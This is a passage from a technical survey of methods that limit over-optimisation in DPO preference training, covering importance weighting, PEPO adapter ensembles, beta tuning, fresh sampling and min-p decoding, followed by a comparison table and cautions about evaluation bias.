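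Their remedy multiplies the loss on each pair by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model, up to a cap $c$:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\; c\right)$$

The preprint prints a maximum here, although its text describes a cap. A developer who copied the printed formula would set a floor instead.

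Suppose the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 4 and the rejected one's by 14, as in the earlier example of likelihood displacement. The weight is then $e^{-18}$, or about one in 66 million, so the pair has practically no influence. Training on the pair therefore does no further damage, but it also cannot restore the preferred response.

The method calculates its weights using only log-probabilities that DPO already computes. Nguyen and colleagues report that it reduces over-optimisation, especially when $\beta$ is small, and outperforms other methods designed to do the same. Their proof assumes that the reference model generated the responses. Much preference data comes from other models, and in those cases the weights correct for the wrong starting distribution.

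### Ensembles

PEPO, from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, does not require knowledge of the distribution the responses came from. The developer splits the preference pairs into two or three parts and trains a separate adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, the practical version takes the lowest probability that any adapter gives each possible next token, then rescales these values to sum to one.

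Suppose one adapter gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. Averaging the two would leave the first token at 0.43. Taking the minimum for each token and rescaling gives 0.20, 0.72 and 0.08, which lowers the first token further because the second adapter gives it little probability. The minimum helps little if both adapters overrate the same token. Squeezing could cause this, because all the adapters start from the same model.

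The researchers trained models on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. With Llama-3.1-8B, PEPO reached 76.1%, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an NLL term. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These figures come from each method's best epoch, so they do not measure how easy it is to know when to stop training. But PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off during training, while DPO's dropped.

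PEPO's extra computation comes mainly at generation time, since every token requires a prediction from each adapter. Training takes about as much computation as DPO because each adapter trains on only part of the data. With too many adapters, performance gets worse because each has too few pairs to learn from. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so a developer can't easily use its output as the starting point for another training stage.

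PEPO's theoretical guarantee applies to a finite list of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the number of possible responses. That number is enormous for text, so the practical case for PEPO depends on the experiments.

### Total probability and outlier tokens

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, presented at ICML in 2026, adds a term that maintains the sum of the preferred and rejected responses' length-normalised probabilities, each of which is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If the two values start at 0.37 and 0.33, the preferred response can rise to 0.40 while the rejected one falls to 0.30, but the term opposes a fall in both. Unlike an NLL term, it allows the preferred response to gain only as much as the rejected one loses.

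The researchers report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A rise from 30% to 36%, for example, would be a 20% relative gain.

They also found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the change in likelihood. They use this to explain how DPO can improve answers while making the preferred responses less likely. Suppose a 200-token response's log-probability falls by 10. If the fall is spread evenly, each token becomes about 5% less likely. If five tokens account for 8 of the 10, each of those keeps about 20% of its probability, while the other 195 become about 1% less likely. The average fall in log-probability per token is the same in both cases, but in the second, most tokens are almost as likely as before.

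This is another reason for a regulariser to respond to individual positions and not to an average over the response.

### A larger β or a lower learning rate

Developers can restrain drift without extra compute per run by raising $\beta$ or lowering the learning rate. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that the two settings are not independent. The gradient has $\beta$ as a factor, so with plain gradient descent, doubling $\beta$ doubles the first update, just as doubling the learning rate would. Doubling $\beta$ also halves the margin at which the model reaches a given confidence.

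Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when its gradient weight falls below a tolerance $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ gives the final margin:

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

With $\tau = 0.0006$, close to Kruzhilov's estimate for one setup, the final margin is zero at $\beta = 0.001$, about 460 at $\beta = 0.0028$, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. Drift is therefore greatest at an intermediate $\beta$. Kruzhilov observed this pattern when training Qwen3-4B, where the KL divergence per token was 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$.

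Most of the values of $\beta$ in the experiments above are past that peak, where raising $\beta$ reduces drift. The position of the peak depends on the learning rate, the length of the run and the optimiser. AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales its updates, which partly hides the effect. A developer who changes $\beta$ should therefore retune the learning rate and compare runs by their margins or KL divergence rather than their loss, because runs with different $\beta$ can have almost the same loss but very different amounts of drift.

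### Fresh samples and more varied data

Sampling new responses from the current model addresses the problem Nguyen and colleagues identify, because the pairs change as the model changes. The rejected responses are also more probable under the current model, which should reduce squeezing. But over-optimisation still occurs. Earlier experiments they cite found that models trained with either online or offline methods deteriorate as they drift, though those trained offline deteriorate more.

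In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO that samples new solutions throughout training scored 58.0% on GSM8K, against 49.1% for DPO, but used 2.8 GPU-hours instead of 0.33. At 0.5 billion parameters, it used 6.1 GPU-hours instead of 0.07 and scored slightly lower than DPO. GRPO also learns from whether the answer is correct instead of from preference pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling. For open-ended requests, the developer would also need people or a reward model to judge each new response, and training can over-optimise a reward model too.

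Collecting labels from several people for each preference pair could help without changing the training method. If four people label the same pair and three prefer the same response, the ideal DPO margin is $\log 3/\beta$, or about 11 at $\beta = 0.1$. With a single label it is infinite. Repeated labels therefore restrain training most on pairs where people disagree, whereas label smoothing restrains it equally on every pair. However, four labels per pair cost four times as much to collect as one, and the ideal margin is still infinite when all four people agree.

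Collecting several preferred responses to each prompt could also keep distributions broad, as Spectrum Tuning did in supervised training. No known experiment in DPO compares more varied preference pairs with an adaptive regulariser.

### Changing the sampling method

Temperature and min-p sampling require no training, and a developer can choose different settings for each task. Suppose training has left one token with a probability of 97.9%, a good alternative with 2%, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens sharing the remaining 0.1% equally. A temperature of 2 raises the alternative to 6.6%, but also raises the unsuitable tokens to a combined 47%. If min-p first removes every token with less than 1% of the leading token's probability, the unsuitable tokens are gone and the same temperature raises the alternative to 12.5%.

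Min-p also adapts to each position. If a model asked for a random number from 0 to 10 gives all eleven numbers the same probability, min-p keeps them all, whereas a floor on the total probability of the top 10 tokens would penalise the model. Min-p therefore removes stray tokens without narrowing distributions that should be broad. Slocum and colleagues found that an entropy bonus during training did not always beat sampling methods of this kind.

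Neither method can restore what the model lost in training. If training has reduced the probability of a good alternative to one in a million, min-p will remove it along with the unsuitable tokens. Neither method changes which token is most likely, so a model that favours "Sydney" as the capital of Australia will still do so.

### The options side by side

| Remedy | What the developer measures | What changes | Extra computation | Evidence |
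|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout or noise triggered by entropy | Token entropy | Dropout rate or noise level | Small | None in DPO |
| Entropy or top-k mass penalty | Token entropy or top-k mass | Penalty or its coefficient | Small | Gains in reinforcement learning; none in DPO |
| Fixed NLL term | Nothing during training | Nothing; the weight is fixed | Almost none | Large gain on GSM8K, small on open-ended requests |
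| DPO-Positive | Preferred response's probability against the reference | Penalty on that response | Almost none | +3.85 points on GSM8K, not significant after correction |
| β-DPO | Pair quality and difficulty | $\beta$ | Little | Unstable in Li's test |
| SP²DPO | Other models' ratings of each pair | $\beta$ for each pair | Up to nine model calls per pair | Best version ahead of a tuned $\beta$ on two of four models |
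| SquaredPO | Each response's probability against the reference | Effective $\beta$ | Almost none | No collapse in four epochs, but little improvement |
| Importance weighting | Both responses' probabilities against the reference | Weight of each pair | Almost none | Reported gains, mainly at small $\beta$ |
| PEPO | Agreement between adapters | Probabilities at generation | Several predictions per token | Ahead of χPO and an NLL term on two models |
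| Holding total probability | Combined probability of both responses | Penalty | Little | Reported gains on chat and general benchmarks |
| Larger $\beta$ or lower learning rate | Margin or KL divergence | One fixed setting | None per run | Less drift above the peak |
| Fresh samples | Quality of new responses | Training data | About 8 times DPO's in one test | Higher accuracy at 1.5B, not at 0.5B |
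| Temperature and min-p | Next-token distribution | Sampling probabilities | Almost none | Competitive with an entropy bonus |

### Length, judges and unequal tuning

Answer length can change which method appears best. With Mistral-7B, SP²DPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (27.8% against 26.8%) but a lower one after correction for length (31.2% against 32.6%). With Qwen3-4B, even random values of $\beta$ gave a higher raw win rate than the tuned fixed value (19.3% against 18.9%), but a lower one after the correction. A regulariser that makes answers longer could therefore look like an improvement on raw win rate.

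The correction deals only with length, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may still favour certain phrasing or presentation. Most of the open-ended comparisons above rely on AlpacaEval or on GPT-4 as a judge, so they could share this bias. Exact scoring has its own problems, as the format of SimPO's answers showed.

Unequal tuning can also favour either the adaptive method or the simpler one. He and colleagues chose the best of at least nine SP²DPO schedules for each model but the best of only three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and made both choices using the test benchmark. If scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of nine equally good settings would beat the best of three by about 0.6 points on average. Their schedules could also set $\beta$ as low as 0.03, while the lowest fixed value they tried was 0.1.

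The SquaredPO experiment instead favours DPO, because it used settings chosen for DPO. But its $\beta$ of 0.01 lets the model drift far from the reference model, so the experiment does not show whether SquaredPO would beat DPO with a larger $\beta$. Li gave every method its default settings, which may have put SimPO at a disadvantage. SimPO divides log-probabilities by response length, so with the same $\beta$ of 0.1, its initial gradient on a 200-token response is about 160 times smaller than DPO's, although the optimiser offsets much of this.

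A fair comparison would give every method the same number of trial runs, including runs that vary $\beta$, the learning rate and the stopping time. The experimenter would choose the best settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, with enough seeds to detect a difference of a point or two.
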